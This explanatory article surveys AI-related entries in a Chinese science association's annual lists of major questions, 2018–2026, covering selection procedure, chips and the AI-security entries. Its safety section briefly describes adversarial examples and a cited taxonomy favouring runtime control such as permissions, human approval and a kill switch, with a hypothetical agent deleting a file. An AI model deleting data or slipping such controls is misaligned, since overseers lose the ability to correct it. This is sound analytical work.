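# AI in the China Association for Science and Technology's Annual Lists of Major Scientific Questions, 2018–2026

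## What are the lists, and how are the questions chosen?

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) is the Party-led national body to which China's scientific societies belong. Every year since 2018, it has used its annual meeting to release a list of open problems it considers important in science, engineering and industry. The lists had 279 entries in total by July 2026. They cover all of natural science and engineering, from the Hodge conjecture in pure mathematics to coal mines more than a kilometre deep, and have included artificial intelligence from the first year. What readers can infer about Chinese research from an entry depends a good deal on who proposed it and who voted for it, and CAST changed who does each in 2025.

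### CAST and its place in the Party-state

In its English newsletter, CAST (2022) called itself the world's largest non-governmental organisation of scientific and technical professionals, with 211 member societies and local branches across China. It is non-governmental only in the sense that it is not a government department. In China, it usually describes itself as a bridge linking the Party and government with scientists. It has a leading group of Party members, and an official of that group attended the meeting that settled the 2025 list. In July 2026, CAST's national committee elected Wang Guangqian, a vice-chair of China's national political advisory body, as president. Liu Zhen (2026), in *王光谦当选中国科协第十一届全国委员会主席*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Wang told the committee CAST's services must follow wherever the Party directs its central work.

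The member societies are scholarly bodies. A national society covers one discipline or profession, such as chemistry, mechanics, or image and graphics, and draws its members from universities, institutes and companies. Until 2025 these societies supplied most of the questions.

CAST is separate from the two bodies that pay for much of China's civilian research, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Natural Science Foundation. Its announcements of the 2022, 2023 and 2025 lists promise publicity and follow-up for the entries, but no budget. The ministry funds national programmes. In its call for industrial software projects, *“工业软件”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南* (2023), it planned 30 projects with 445 million yuan of state funds and set the minimum that applicants for most project types had to add from other sources. The foundation gives research grants. On 7 July 2025, the day after CAST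 released that year's list, the foundation announced a pilot scheme for "non-consensus" projects, meaning research directions on which experts disagree strongly but which might lead to a breakthrough. CAST's list, by contrast, consists of ideas that won a vote. The journal *Science and Technology Review* (科技导报) reported both announcements in *中国科协发布十大科学、工程和产业技术难题* (2025).

### Categories, fields and totals

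Since 2021 each list has had three groups. When it announced the 2022 list, CAST (2022) described frontier scientific questions as important for guiding scientific advances, engineering challenges as critical for engineering innovation, and industrial technology questions as playing a leading role in industrial development. The submission template, *前沿科学问题撰写格式模板*, requires a different argument for each group. Proposers of a frontier question explain how an answer would advance scientific understanding and society. For an engineering challenge, they explain what a solution would do for major projects and productivity, and for an industrial question, what it would do for industrial upgrading and for the resilience and security of supply chains.

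In practice, the boundaries between the question categories are not strict. A retrospective table of the early entries, *2018-2021年重大问题难题清单*, lists the difficulties of building the Sichuan–Tibet railway among the frontier scientific questions of 2018. In 2025, CAST saw a need to clarify the boundary between engineering and industrial questions.

The lists also span ten fields:

- basic mathematics, physics and chemistry
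- earth science
- ecology and environment
- manufacturing
- information technology
- advanced materials
- resources and energy
- aerospace
- agriculture
- life and health

Most AI questions fall under information technology. The sorting by field is also rough. For example, the retrospective table lists under earth science a magnetic-levitation railway meant to run through a low-pressure tube at 1,000 kilometres an hour or more. Counts by field are therefore likely to include some oddly placed entries.

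The first list was the longest, with 34 frontier questions and 26 engineering challenges, 60 entries in all. CAST cut the list to 20 entries, ten in each category, for both 2019 and 2020. A new industrial category brought it to 30 in 2021, and the lists of 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026 also have 30 entries each. These figures add up to 250, so the official total of 279 leaves 29 for 2023.

CAST's running totals also put 2023 and 2024 together at 59 entries, since it reported 160 for the first five years and 219 for all the years before 2025. The total is one short because the 2023 engineering group had nine entries instead of ten. CAST gave no reason in its announcement.

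The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published an English translation of CAST (2023) that lists only 28 of the 29 entries. The translation's introduction also gives the number as 28. The missing entry is an industrial question about chiplets, small chips that manufacturers combine in one package to do the work of a single large one. It appears in the full Chinese list that a member society, the Chinese Society for Internal Combustion Engines, attached to its *关于征集2024内燃机及相关行业重大科学问题、工程技术难题和产业技术问题的通知* (2024). Xinhua's *China unveils major sci-tech issues of 2023* (2023) also gives the total as 29. It is unclear whether the entry was missing from CAST's web page or was left out of the translation. The omission matters a little for a study of AI, since chiplets are one route to the computing hardware that AI needs.

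### From proposal to final vote

The engine society's notice shows how a society collected and chose its proposals in 2024, the last year of the old system. CAST's general office had asked national societies, federations of societies, and the science associations of companies and universities for proposals. At the end of January the engine society passed the request to its branches and member organisations, each of which could propose three to five questions. They had until 5 March to fill in an online form. The society then had five days to make its selection through expert recommendation, meetings and a review committee, and its president had to sign the result. It could send CAST three to five questions in each category, up to fifteen in total.

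CAST considered only proposals that followed the template. The title had to be a question, in Chinese and English. The proposal then listed the field, the discipline, the authors and four keywords, followed by a text of about 2,000 Chinese characters. The text had four parts: a short description of the question, its background, the latest progress and remaining difficulties, and the significance of a solution. The engine society also asked its members to concentrate on a few themes, namely "green", carbon neutrality, intelligence and *anquan*, which means both safety and security. In this society at least, questions about intelligent or safe technology were therefore partly a response to that request.

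At CAST, scientists and engineers then voted online, specialists in each field screened the remaining proposals, and a committee made the final choice. CAST counted more than 30,000 participants in recommending and evaluating proposals in 2022. Companies could also take part, and Tencent, one of China's largest internet firms, did so for the first time that year. In 2024, CAST admitted university science associations, including those of Tsinghua and Tongji, according to Global Times' *CAST unveils top scientific, engineering questions for 2024* (2024).

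In 2025 CAST changed how it gathers candidate questions. The Chinese press summarised this as a move from "societies collect questions and vote" to "scientists nominate". Fifty-six "strategic scientists", a Chinese policy term for senior researchers who understand national needs as well as their own field, nominated 90 questions. On 23 June a committee of 23 such scientists, led by CAST's then president Wan Gang, reviewed the nominations and voted. CAST (2025) listed the criteria as position at the scientific frontier, potential for guidance, innovativeness and strategic significance. Younger researchers served as academic secretaries to the nominators and helped refine the questions.

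The reasons given for the change come mainly from people who took part. Chen Jian, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Dai Xiaopei (2025), in *2025重大科学与技术问题难题发布*, that scientists who understand national strategy and the research frontier can identify the key questions more precisely, and that the new method still rests on wide consultation. That is plausible, but the method has drawbacks that Chen did not mention. A few dozen people now supply the questions that about a hundred organisations used to supply. The new system also does less to separate proposers from judges. Dai reports that 23 scientists at the final meeting gave their reasons for recommending shortlisted questions. These seem to have been the committee's 23 members, and if so, they voted on questions they had just argued for.

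The societies still take part, but they now have more influence over who is involved than over which questions are chosen. Liu Zhen (2026), in *中国科协发布2026前沿科学问题*, reports that in 2026 ten national societies and seven federations organised the 70 scientists who recommended 84 questions, and that 23 academicians and other experts judged the questions in the first and final rounds.

| Year | Proposals | Who proposed | Expert reviewers | Entries | Share accepted |
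|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 649 | 107 societies and federations; 8 companies and company associations | no figure given | 30 | 4.6% |
| 2023 | 590 | 89 societies and federations; some company associations | 117 | 29 | 4.9% |
| 2024 | 597 | 102 bodies, now including university associations | 129 | 30 | 5.0% |
| 2025 | 90 | 56 scientists | 23 | 30 | 33% |
| 2026 | 84 | 70 scientists | 23 | 30 | 36% |

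The figures for 2024 come from Chen Zishuai and Deng Xiaoci (2024), in *2024重大科学问题难题权威发布*, who sat in on that year's final meeting.

The acceptance rate rose about sevenfold between 2024 and 2026, mainly because the pool of nominations shrank. CAST selects about thirty entries regardless of how many it receives, and in 2025 the pool was smaller because CAST had moved its screening to an earlier stage. Becoming one of the 56 people invited to nominate was presumably harder than getting a question selected. Invited scientists put forward one or two questions each on average, and each question had a fair chance.

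The 5% figure for the earlier years also doesn't measure an ordinary researcher's chances, because the societies had already rejected proposals that aren't counted in any total. The Chinese Society of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics sent CAST only a few questions a year: four in 2020, four in 2021, two in 2022 and six in 2023, according to its own summary (中国力学学会, 2024). None of the sixteen appears under the same title in the list for its year. One of the 2021 proposals was about how to fly in the upper atmosphere, and a 2023 frontier question was about how a vehicle can manoeuvre there. CAST's announcement doesn't name the proposers, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it may also mean that a rejected question can be selected in a later year.

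For the AI entries, the main consequence of the new procedure is that earlier and later lists are not directly comparable. A question listed in 2023 had usually passed a society's internal selection, an online vote and two rounds of expert review, while one listed in 2026 had the backing of an eminent nominator and a small committee. If AI questions become more frequent or change in character after 2024, the new procedure may be a cause, as may a change in what Chinese researchers care about.

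### Does the order of the entries mean anything?

CAST's English pages call each group a "top 10", and journalists have often written as if the first entry ranked highest. In July 2025, Xinhua reported in *China releases list of key science, engineering challenges amid tech push* that a question on AI security was "leading the list" of frontier questions, but it is sixth in the numbered list in *Science and Technology Review*.

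The question on AI security is sixth among the ten frontier questions of 2025 because the questions are ordered by field. The first five are on the classification of manifolds (mathematics), the Higgs particle (physics), catalysts (chemistry), typhoons (earth science) and large-scale ecosystems (ecology). After AI security (information technology) come molecular machines (materials), dark energy (aerospace), the wild relatives of crops (agriculture) and the microbes of the human body (life and health). This is the order in which the journal lists the ten fields, with manufacturing and energy left out.

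The 2026 list, as printed in *2026重大科学问题、工程技术难题和产业技术问题发布* (Dai Xiaopei, 2026), follows much the same order. The Hodge conjecture comes first, then fusion plasma and the chemistry of electrolytes, then two questions on geography and urban green space. Three AI and computing questions are sixth to eighth, and two biomedical questions come last. Because the questions are ordered by field, an AI question could hardly have come first in either year, however many votes it won. The engineering and industrial groups follow the order of fields more loosely, but most of them also end with agriculture and medicine.

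The pattern does not hold for earlier years. The 2023 frontier questions begin with low-energy AI, then flight in the upper atmosphere, then particle physics. The 2022 questions, as listed in CAST's English newsletter, begin with Alzheimer's disease. The 2024 list did not start in field order either, since Global Times reported that an information technology question, on digital humans and robots with emotions, was "listed first". Yan and Shi (2024), in *AI expected to improve crop yields, food security*, wrote in China Daily that it had "topped" the frontier list. They may well have been right about its position, but CAST's announcements of 2022, 2023 and 2025 contain no scores or vote counts, and nothing in the 2024 coverage connects first place with the most votes.

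## Which AI questions have been listed since 2018?

CAST has no category for AI, so the number of AI questions depends on how they are defined. A *named AI entry* has "artificial intelligence", "AI", "large model" or "agent" in its title. Large models are large neural networks, such as language models, trained on broad data, and agents are AI programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own. A *related AI entry* has none of these terms in its title but is about intelligent machines or the computing hardware for them. The nine lists contain at least 12 named and 22 related entries.

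Deciding which entries count as related takes some judgement, because the Chinese word for "intelligent" (智能) often means little more than "automated" in engineering titles. The table leaves out titles that use the word only to describe how a mine, a factory or a power grid runs. It also leaves out chip manufacturing, such as lithography, and brain–computer interfaces. A looser rule would admit some of these, such as the 2025 brain–computer entry, for which Xinhua described a plan to combine brain imaging with AI analysis in stroke rehabilitation. A stricter rule would drop unmanned farming and some of the general-purpose chips.

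The titles for 2018–2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026 come from complete Chinese lists. The 2022 titles come from an English translation on dagwbl, a personal blog. Xinhua's *China unveils major sci-tech issues of 2022* (2022) confirms four of them, including the one on chips that combine memory and computing. For 2024, Global Times, Xinhua's *China unveils major sci-tech issues for 2024* (2024) and a South China Morning Post story in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, together name only 18 of the 30 titles, so the figures for that year are minimums.

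| Year | Category | Title in English | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Frontier | Deep integration of AI technology with new smart composite materials | Named |
| 2018 | Engineering | Applied research on AI in the development of intelligent driving | Named |
| 2018 | Frontier | Brain-inspired computing | Related |
| 2018 | Frontier | Emotional interaction between people and machines | Related |
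| 2018 | Frontier | Key technologies for close cooperation between people and machines | Related |
| 2018 | Frontier | Key technologies for a new generation of the cognitive internet of things | Related |
| 2018 | Engineering | Simulation of coordinated control for large shared fleets of unmanned vehicles | Related |
| 2019 | Frontier | How intelligence arises in AI systems | Named |
| 2020 | Frontier | How can digital transport infrastructure advance self-driving and vehicle–road coordination? | Related |
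| 2020 | Engineering | How can driverless vehicles navigate precisely when satellites are unavailable? | Related |
| 2021 | Engineering | How to use AI to recognise multiple diseases in medical images and assist diagnosis and treatment | Named |
| 2021 | Industrial | How to develop a surgical robot for body cavities that combines soft robotics with intelligent imaging and control | Related |
| 2022 | Frontier | How to achieve trustworthy, reliable and interpretable AI | Named |
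| 2022 | Industrial | How to engineer and industrialise chips that combine memory and computing | Related |
| 2023 | Frontier | How to achieve low-energy AI | Named |
| 2023 | Engineering | How to grow green, high-quality, high-yield field crops with unmanned technology | Related |
| 2023 | Industrial | How to use China's strengths in information and communications for a rapid breakthrough in chiplets | Related |
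| 2023 | Industrial | How to develop independently controllable system-on-a-chip processors | Related |
| 2024 | Frontier | Digital humans and robots with emotion and intelligence | Related |
| 2024 | Industrial | Independently controllable high-performance graphics processors | Related |
| 2025 | Frontier | New theories and protective systems for AI security from a cryptographic perspective | Named |
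| 2025 | Industrial | Biological vaccines against crop pests and diseases, based on synthetic biology and driven by AI | Named |
| 2025 | Engineering | "Intelligent and simple" networks that merge communication and intelligence | Related |
| 2025 | Industrial | Autonomous mining for deep-space resources | Related |
| 2025 | Industrial | A system for evaluating the autonomy of intelligent unmanned systems in industry | Related |
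| 2025 | Industrial | Bringing high-speed optical links between chips into production | Related |
| 2026 | Frontier | Mechanisms for building 6G communication agent networks with "AI+" | Named |
| 2026 | Engineering | Autonomous exploration and operations by embodied space robots driven by large models | Named |
| 2026 | Engineering | AI-driven design of nutritional factors and intelligent manufacturing of functional foods | Named |
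| 2026 | Industrial | A new paradigm for designing resilient digital systems in the AI era | Named |
| 2026 | Frontier | Measurement and evolution of embodied autonomous intelligence | Related |
| 2026 | Frontier | First principles of biology-like computing and how to realise it at the mesoscopic scale | Related |
| 2026 | Engineering | Building computing centres in space | Related |
| 2026 | Engineering | High-fidelity simulated intelligence driven by the fine structure of the whole brain | Related |

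The counts by year are as follows.

| Year | Named | Related | All entries on the list | Named and related as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 5 | 60 | 12% |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 7% |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 7% |
| 2023 | 1 | 3 | 29 | 14% |
| 2024 | at least 0 | at least 2 | 30 | at least 7% |
| 2025 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 20% |
| 2026 | 4 | 4 | 30 | 27% |

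### Mechanisms, vehicles and medicine, 2018–2021

The first list included brain-inspired computing, which means hardware and software that copy how nerve cells work. An ordinary computer stores and processes data in separate places, while in a brain the connections between cells do both, and much of the network is inactive at any given moment. Engineers hope that machines built this way will need much less power.

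The 2019 question, how intelligence arises in AI systems, is the most general of the named entries. Researchers can describe exactly how a neural network adjusts its internal numbers during training but may be unable to explain why the trained network can translate a sentence. The problem does not appear in this form in any later named entry.

Most of the other early entries concern particular uses of AI, four of them in road vehicles. The 2018 list included one on AI for intelligent driving and another on managing shared fleets of unmanned vehicles. No 2020 title named AI, but two concerned driverless cars. One was about building sensors and communication equipment into roads to help the car. The other, which China Daily (2020) summarised as navigation "without satellite technologies", was about places where a car cannot rely on a satellite signal, such as tunnels. The *2018-2021年重大问题难题清单*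 lists both under earth science, so the information technology questions for 2020 include none on AI. No known title after 2020 mentions self-driving cars. Perhaps proposers came to see them as a matter for companies, but CAST does not explain why subjects drop out.

The 2021 medical entry is about software that can recognise several diseases in scans and help doctors with diagnosis and treatment. This is harder than detecting a single disease because a patient may have more than one condition, and each may look different on different scanners.

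### Chips and energy, 2022–2025

Every list from 2022 to 2025 had at least one entry on processors or the connections between them. Earlier chip entries were mostly about manufacturing: lithography and defect detection in 2020, and measuring tiny structures in three-dimensional chips in 2021.

The 2022 entry on chips that combine memory and computing addresses the same inefficiency as brain-inspired computing. To run a neural network, a processor has to fetch a very large set of stored numbers repeatedly, and moving them can take more energy than the arithmetic. A chip that does the arithmetic where the numbers are stored avoids much of this movement. The 2023 list includes the broader problem of low-energy AI. CAST published that title without further explanation, and it does not specify whether the answer should come from better chips, smaller models or a different kind of computing.

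Two other 2023 entries concern chips, one on chiplets and one on systems-on-a-chip, which put a processor and its supporting parts on one piece of silicon. The title of the system-on-a-chip entry contains the phrase "independently controllable" (自主可控), a Chinese policy term for technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. The phrase also appears in the 2024 entry on graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs were built to draw images, but they do many simple calculations at the same time, which also suits neural networks. Most large AI models run on GPUs or similar chips.

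The argument for the GPU entry was more about dependence on foreign suppliers than science. Global Times reported that Nvidia, AMD and Intel supply most of the GPUs in China's computer networks. Chinese scientists saw little problem in civilian use, but serious security and supply risks in government, the military and the economy. Chen and Deng interviewed two executives of a Shenzhen company that works on GPUs. Its chairman, Zhang Jian, suggested starting with chips for AI computing before attempting the full range of uses, and expected an all-round breakthrough in about five years. Zhang's company would benefit from such a programme, so his forecast deserves some caution.

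### The proposal for emotional machines

The best-documented AI entry is the 2024 question on digital humans and robots with both emotion and intelligence. A digital human is a computer-generated figure that can hold a conversation. The China Society of Image and Graphics proposed the question. According to Global Times, the society's members argued that the research would help develop general AI and make intelligent systems more pleasant and efficient to use. They also expected a better understanding of how emotions work to suggest new designs for AI systems.

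Gao Yue, an associate professor at Tsinghua University and one of the proposers, set out the technical case in Global Times' *Chinese top university professor highlights need to research on robots* (2024). In Gao's view, AI research had treated emotion analysis and intelligent computation largely as separate subjects. Gao described three problems in joining them:

- **Perception.** A system has to combine signals from different channels, such as face, voice and text, even when they disagree.
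- **Individual differences.** People show feelings differently, and the same person's feelings change with time and surroundings, so one general model is not enough.
- **Expression.** A robot's own emotional behaviour has to look natural, which depends on its body and sensors as well as its software.

Gao's proposed uses for the robots include monitoring patients' moods during recovery, adapting lessons to students, keeping children and old people company, and adjusting the pace of factory work to how workers feel. The English interview also lists psychological support to strengthen soldiers' resilience and combat effectiveness, a use that Chen and Deng's Chinese article does not mention. Both versions give three to five years from development to first use. For widespread use, the Chinese article gives five to ten years, while the English interview gives a *further* five to ten.

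These are a proposer's hopes for the field, and neither article reports a test of whether such machines help patients or students. Emotional interaction between people and machines was already a frontier question in 2018. Six years later, the proposal had expanded from that interaction problem to a whole class of products.

The same society also recommended the GPU entry, so both known AI-related entries of 2024 came from one society. If it had chosen differently, the 2024 list might have had no AI-related entries.

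### AI as a tool in other fields

In some entries, AI is a tool for work in another field. The first was the 2018 entry on smart composites, materials that can sense and respond to their surroundings, followed by the 2021 entry on medical scans. The 2025 and 2026 lists each have an example from biology. The 2025 entry is about using synthetic biology and AI to develop crop vaccines that respond to pests and diseases. The 2026 entry is about using AI to help design nutritional ingredients with particular effects on the body, and making the foods on intelligent production lines.

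Communication networks are a closer fit because AI would become part of the system. Zhang Ping, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Xinhua in 2025 that existing networks suffer from theoretical limits, inflexibility and a lack of built-in intelligence. More bandwidth and higher speeds demand more resources. The listed alternative is a network that uses AI to simplify its own design and waste less. CAST (2025) linked the idea to 6G, the planned successor to 5G, and described a network that actively supports industry rather than only carrying its data.

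The 2026 list extends this to 6G networks of AI agents. Agents in such a network would presumably exchange information and divide tasks among themselves, with the network managing their connections. "AI+" is the government's slogan for using AI throughout the economy. CAST listed the 2025 version as an engineering challenge and the 2026 version as a frontier scientific question about underlying mechanisms, although the later title sounds no less practical.

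### Robots, brains and space in 2026

Three of the ten frontier questions of 2026 concern intelligent machines or computing. One is the 6G entry, and another is about measuring embodied intelligence, meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical body such as a robot. The third is about biology-like computing at the mesoscopic scale, which lies between single molecules and objects large enough to see. Living cells process information with chemical reactions and electrical signals, in conditions where an ordinary chip would not work. The question is which basic principles make this possible and how engineers could build devices that use them. This count excludes the similar-sounding entry on organoid chips, which is about growing living tissue on a chip for biomedical research.

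The engineering entry on "high-fidelity simulated intelligence" follows the brain more closely than the 2018 entry on brain-inspired computing. The idea is to simulate the fine structure of a whole brain, down to its cells and their connections, in the hope of reproducing its intelligence. Large language models, by contrast, get their abilities mainly from training on data, and their design copies the brain only loosely.

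Two more engineering entries of 2026 concern AI in space. Radio signals take several minutes or more to reach Mars, so an operator on Earth cannot steer a robot there from moment to moment. The proposed robots would use a large model to interpret what they see and decide what to do next. The autonomous mining entry of 2025 involves the same difficulty. The second entry is about computing centres in space, which would process data in orbit, such as satellite images that would otherwise have to be sent to the ground first. These centres would have plentiful sunlight for power, but would have to survive radiation and shed heat without air to carry it away.

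### When did large models arrive?

The space robot entry is the first title confirmed to contain "large model" (大模型). The term does not appear in any title for 2018–2023 or 2025, or in the 18 known titles for 2024. CAST published three lists between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the list that Dai reported in July 2026.

Large models first appear in the 2026 list, which is late for the technology that dominated AI in the preceding years, and the model in that entry is a component of a robot. The words "agent" and "embodied" also appear for the first time in 2026. No known title is about how language models reason, why they make things up or how to train them better. This may be because the lists favour problems that a discipline can present as its own. Companies did much of the work on language models, and they supplied few of the proposals even before 2025.

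### Is there a trend?

The table partly supports the idea that AI questions moved from mechanisms and single applications towards hardware, robots, agents and uses in other sciences. Hardware is the clearest case, with an entry on processors or chip connections every year from 2022 to 2025. Agents and large models first appear in 2026. But robots, vehicles and AI as a tool were on the lists from the start, and questions about mechanisms remain in 2026, with entries on biology-like computing and the simulated brain.

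Entries that name AI have become more frequent. Half of the twelve known ones are on the 2025 and 2026 lists, which contain little more than a fifth of all entries. If the twelve were distributed at random among the 279 entries, six or more would fall on those two lists about one time in forty. This calculation somewhat overstates the trend, because the two years were chosen after the counts were known. The probability would rise to about one in eighteen if just two of the twelve unknown titles from 2024 named AI.

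The increase also coincides with the new selection procedure of 2025, which may explain part of it. The pool of nominations is so small that two or three nominators interested in AI can double a year's count.

The count also depends on how titles are worded. The 2026 food entry counts as a named AI entry because its title begins with "AI-driven". The 2025 list printed by *Science and Technology Review* includes an engineering challenge on developing new drugs from clinical and biological "big data". That entry counts as neither named nor related, though AI could easily play as large a part in it as in the food entry. As "AI" becomes a more attractive word for titles, the number of named entries can rise even if the research stays the same.

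## What do the lists ask about AI safety and trustworthiness?

Trust or safety is the main question in two entries, the 2022 one on trustworthy AI and the 2025 one on cryptography. Three others, from 2025 and 2026, relate to safety through testing or resilience. None of the 267 known titles is about an AI system that pursues the wrong goals or escapes human control.

### Trustworthy AI, 2022

In its English newsletter, CAST translated the 2022 question as "Towards credible, reliable, and explainable use of artificial intelligence technology". "Credible" presumably stands for 可信, which is usually translated as "trustworthy". The newsletter does not identify the proposer or explain the question. CAST honoured 28 national societies that year as "excellent recommenders", but its announcement does not link them to particular questions. The best guide to the question's meaning is therefore how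 Chinese researchers used the same words at the time.

A *reliable* system keeps working when conditions differ from those in its training data. Software that reads X-rays well in one hospital may do badly in another with different scanners. A reliable system also withstands deliberate interference. An attacker can change an image of a stop sign so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a neural network mistakes the sign for something else. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example.

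An *explainable* system lets people find out why it reached a decision. Engineers can build it from rules simple enough to read, or train a large network and then calculate which parts of the input most influenced the output. Large networks often perform better, but an explanation calculated afterwards can look convincing and still misdescribe what the network did.

*Trustworthy* is the broadest of the three words. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a Chinese document that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated, lists stability, explainability and fairness as the core concerns. It also calls for privacy protection and clear responsibilities. The CAST entry's title mentions reliability and explainability but not fairness or responsibility, which are harder to treat as purely technical problems.

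The entry also raised a concern on which the state was already funding research. The 2022 guide to a national research plan on explainable AI, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, describes deep learning as hard to explain and vulnerable to adversarial examples. The plan aims to address these problems by combining learning with rules. For instance, a network might recognise the objects in a scene, and the system would then apply written rules to draw conclusions, so that a person could check the reasoning.

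### Does the 2025 title mean safety or security?

The title of the 2025 entry contains the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety (the avoidance of accidental harm) and security (resistance to attack), so the entry could be about either. A self-driving car has a safety problem if it misjudges a bend, and a security problem if someone can take over its steering by radio.

The English translation can vary even within a single text. The Chinese abstract of *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory*, a paper in a Chinese computing journal, uses the phrase 安全问题 throughout, but the English version has "safety issues" in one sentence and "security issues" in the next. Other Chinese researchers use the English word "security" in its narrow sense. The survey *Artificial intelligence security and privacy* (2025), for example, catalogues attacks on AI systems, during training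 and in use, and defences against them.

"Security" is a better translation than "safety" for the 2025 entry. The title, as *Science and Technology Review* printed it, also includes the term "protection system" (防护体系), and cryptography is the study of keeping information secret and authentic despite an adversary. The proposer's examples are about fraud and privacy.

### What the proposer of the cryptography entry wants

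Wang Xiaoyun, a Tsinghua University professor and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposed the question and explained it to the Party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, in *战略科学家为何关心这些问题难题* (2025). The aim is to move AI *anquan* from defences based on experience to defences that can be verified mathematically.

Wang said that AI-generated pictures are now so realistic that people cannot tell them from photographs, and that criminals can use them in telephone and online fraud. Cryptographers can, for example, design hidden watermarks for pictures and prove that the watermarks have certain properties. They can also prove where an edited picture came from without revealing the original. Wang described the field as young, with research under way in China and abroad, and recommended the question so that more AI specialists and cryptographers would notice the field and work together.

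The two kinds of defence differ in how researchers establish that they work. In much of AI security, researchers try the attacks they know, repair the weaknesses they find and wait for someone to invent a new attack. Cryptographers first specify what an attacker can see, how much computing power the attacker has and what counts as success. They then try to prove that every attacker within those limits has only a negligible chance of succeeding, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/*n*^*k* for any fixed *k* as the length *n* of the secret key grows. Such proofs usually assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice, and they do not cover attacks outside the specified limits, such as bribing an employee for the key.

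Cryptography has several uses in AI beyond the two that Wang mentioned:

- **Computing on encrypted data.** A hospital encrypts a scan and sends it to a company. The company runs its model on the encrypted scan and returns an encrypted diagnosis, which only the hospital can read. The method protects the patient's privacy, but the calculation takes far longer than on ordinary data.
- **Proving which model produced an output.** A company publishes a short digital fingerprint of its model. With each answer it supplies a proof that the model with that fingerprint, given this input, produced this output. A customer or inspector can check the proof without seeing the model, and can detect whether the company has substituted a cheaper one.

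A watermark's low false-alarm rate is an example of a provable property. Suppose a generator hides 200 bits in each picture, and a secret key determines what they should be. In a picture without the mark, each bit has a 50% chance of matching the key, so about 100 will match. If a detector requires at least 150 matches, the probability that it flags an unmarked picture is less than one in a hundred billion. It is much harder to guarantee that the mark will survive deliberate attempts to remove it. A fraudster can also use a generator that adds no watermark, so watermarks help against fraud only if the makers of most good generators adopt them.

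### An example: proving the origin of an edited photograph

Wang's second example uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing why. Wang did not describe the procedure, but if a newspaper wants to publish part of a photograph and keep a bystander's face private, a common design works as follows.

1. The camera contains a secret key. When it takes the photograph, it uses the key to compute a digital signature, a number that anyone can check against the maker's public key. If a single pixel changes, the signature no longer fits.
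2. The editor crops out the bystander. The signature does not fit the cropped picture, and the newspaper cannot publish the original for comparison without showing the face.
3. The editor's computer creates a proof of this statement: "There is an original with a valid signature from such a camera, and cropping it in this way gives the published picture."
4. A reader's computer checks the proof using the published picture, the description of the crop and the public key. It never receives the original.

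With this method, a forger who has no signed original has almost no chance of producing a valid proof, and the proof reveals nothing about the removed part of the picture except that it existed. However, the signature proves only that a camera recorded the picture. Someone can point a genuine camera at a screen showing a fake, and a crop with a valid proof can still mislead readers by removing context.

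### The limits of mathematical proof

The same limit applies to proofs about AI models. A proof that a particular model produced an answer is still valid when the answer is false or the model is malicious. Encryption protects harmful requests as well as innocent ones. None of these tools can determine whether a model's aims are good, because a proof requires an exact statement and researchers have no exact definition of good aims.

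*A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory* adds a further difficulty, which comes from logic. The paper sorts safety problems into three levels:

- **R1:** A procedure can settle in advance whether the system is safe. The paper puts every problem that engineering can solve at this level.
- **R2:** People can only discover afterwards that a system is unsafe. If an agent runs indefinitely, for instance, its records will show that it has deleted a file, but they can never show that it won't.
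- **R3:** No procedure is guaranteed to find even the failures that exist. According to the paper, AI risks have not yet reached this level.

The paper therefore recommends moving from proof in advance to control during operation, with isolation, limited permissions, human approval, ways to undo actions and ultimately a "kill switch". This is largely compatible with Wang's programme, whose examples are about individual pictures. A computer can check a finished picture or calculation, but it is much harder to prove how an agent will behave in every situation it may meet. Wang's programme could make the records and permissions in such a control system harder to forge, though people would still have to decide what to permit.

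### Testing autonomy and designing for resilience

For the other three entries, CAST's published lists offer only titles, so their connection with safety is an inference.

The 2025 industrial question calls for a system to evaluate the autonomous abilities of intelligent unmanned systems, a term that covers drones, driverless vehicles and robots. Engineers have had scales for this since at least 2002, when the US Air Force Research Laboratory defined ten levels of autonomy for drones, from remote piloting to full autonomy. A good test would help a buyer decide how far to trust a machine without supervision. But a high score would not mean that a machine is safe, because a drone that can choose its own route may score higher than one that waits for instructions and may also do more damage when it is wrong.

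Work on such tests was already under way when CAST released the list. Less than three months later, on 29 September 2025, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control issued *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), a standard for testing how unmanned systems perceive, decide and act together. Standards usually take longer than that to write, so the listed question is unlikely to have prompted this one.

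The 2026 frontier question on the "measurement and evolution" of embodied autonomous intelligence is about similar tests at a more basic level. Language models can all answer the same questions, but a robot's result also depends on its body and surroundings. A robot that can clear one kitchen table may fail at the next. "Evolution" could refer to robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. In that case a safety test would gradually go out of date, and someone would have to decide when to repeat it. The word could equally refer to how such intelligence develops in general, which would have little to do with safety.

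The 2026 industrial question is about redesigning digital systems for *wangluo* resilience (网络韧性) in the AI era, according to the list in Guangming Online. *Wangluo* can mean either "network" or "cyber". Designers who aim for resilience rather than protection assume some failures and attacks will get through, and plan how the system will keep running and recover. The title doesn't specify whether AI is a new tool for attackers, a new tool for defenders or the part of the system that needs protecting.

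Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) address the last of these possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*. They divide an AI system's resilience into robustness, defence, recovery and the ability to evolve. They also complain that existing tests lack realistic settings and that researchers pay too little attention to large models. Their review shows what Chinese specialists mean by resilience, but the CAST title is broad enough to include digital systems without AI.

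### Why is there nothing on alignment or loss of control?

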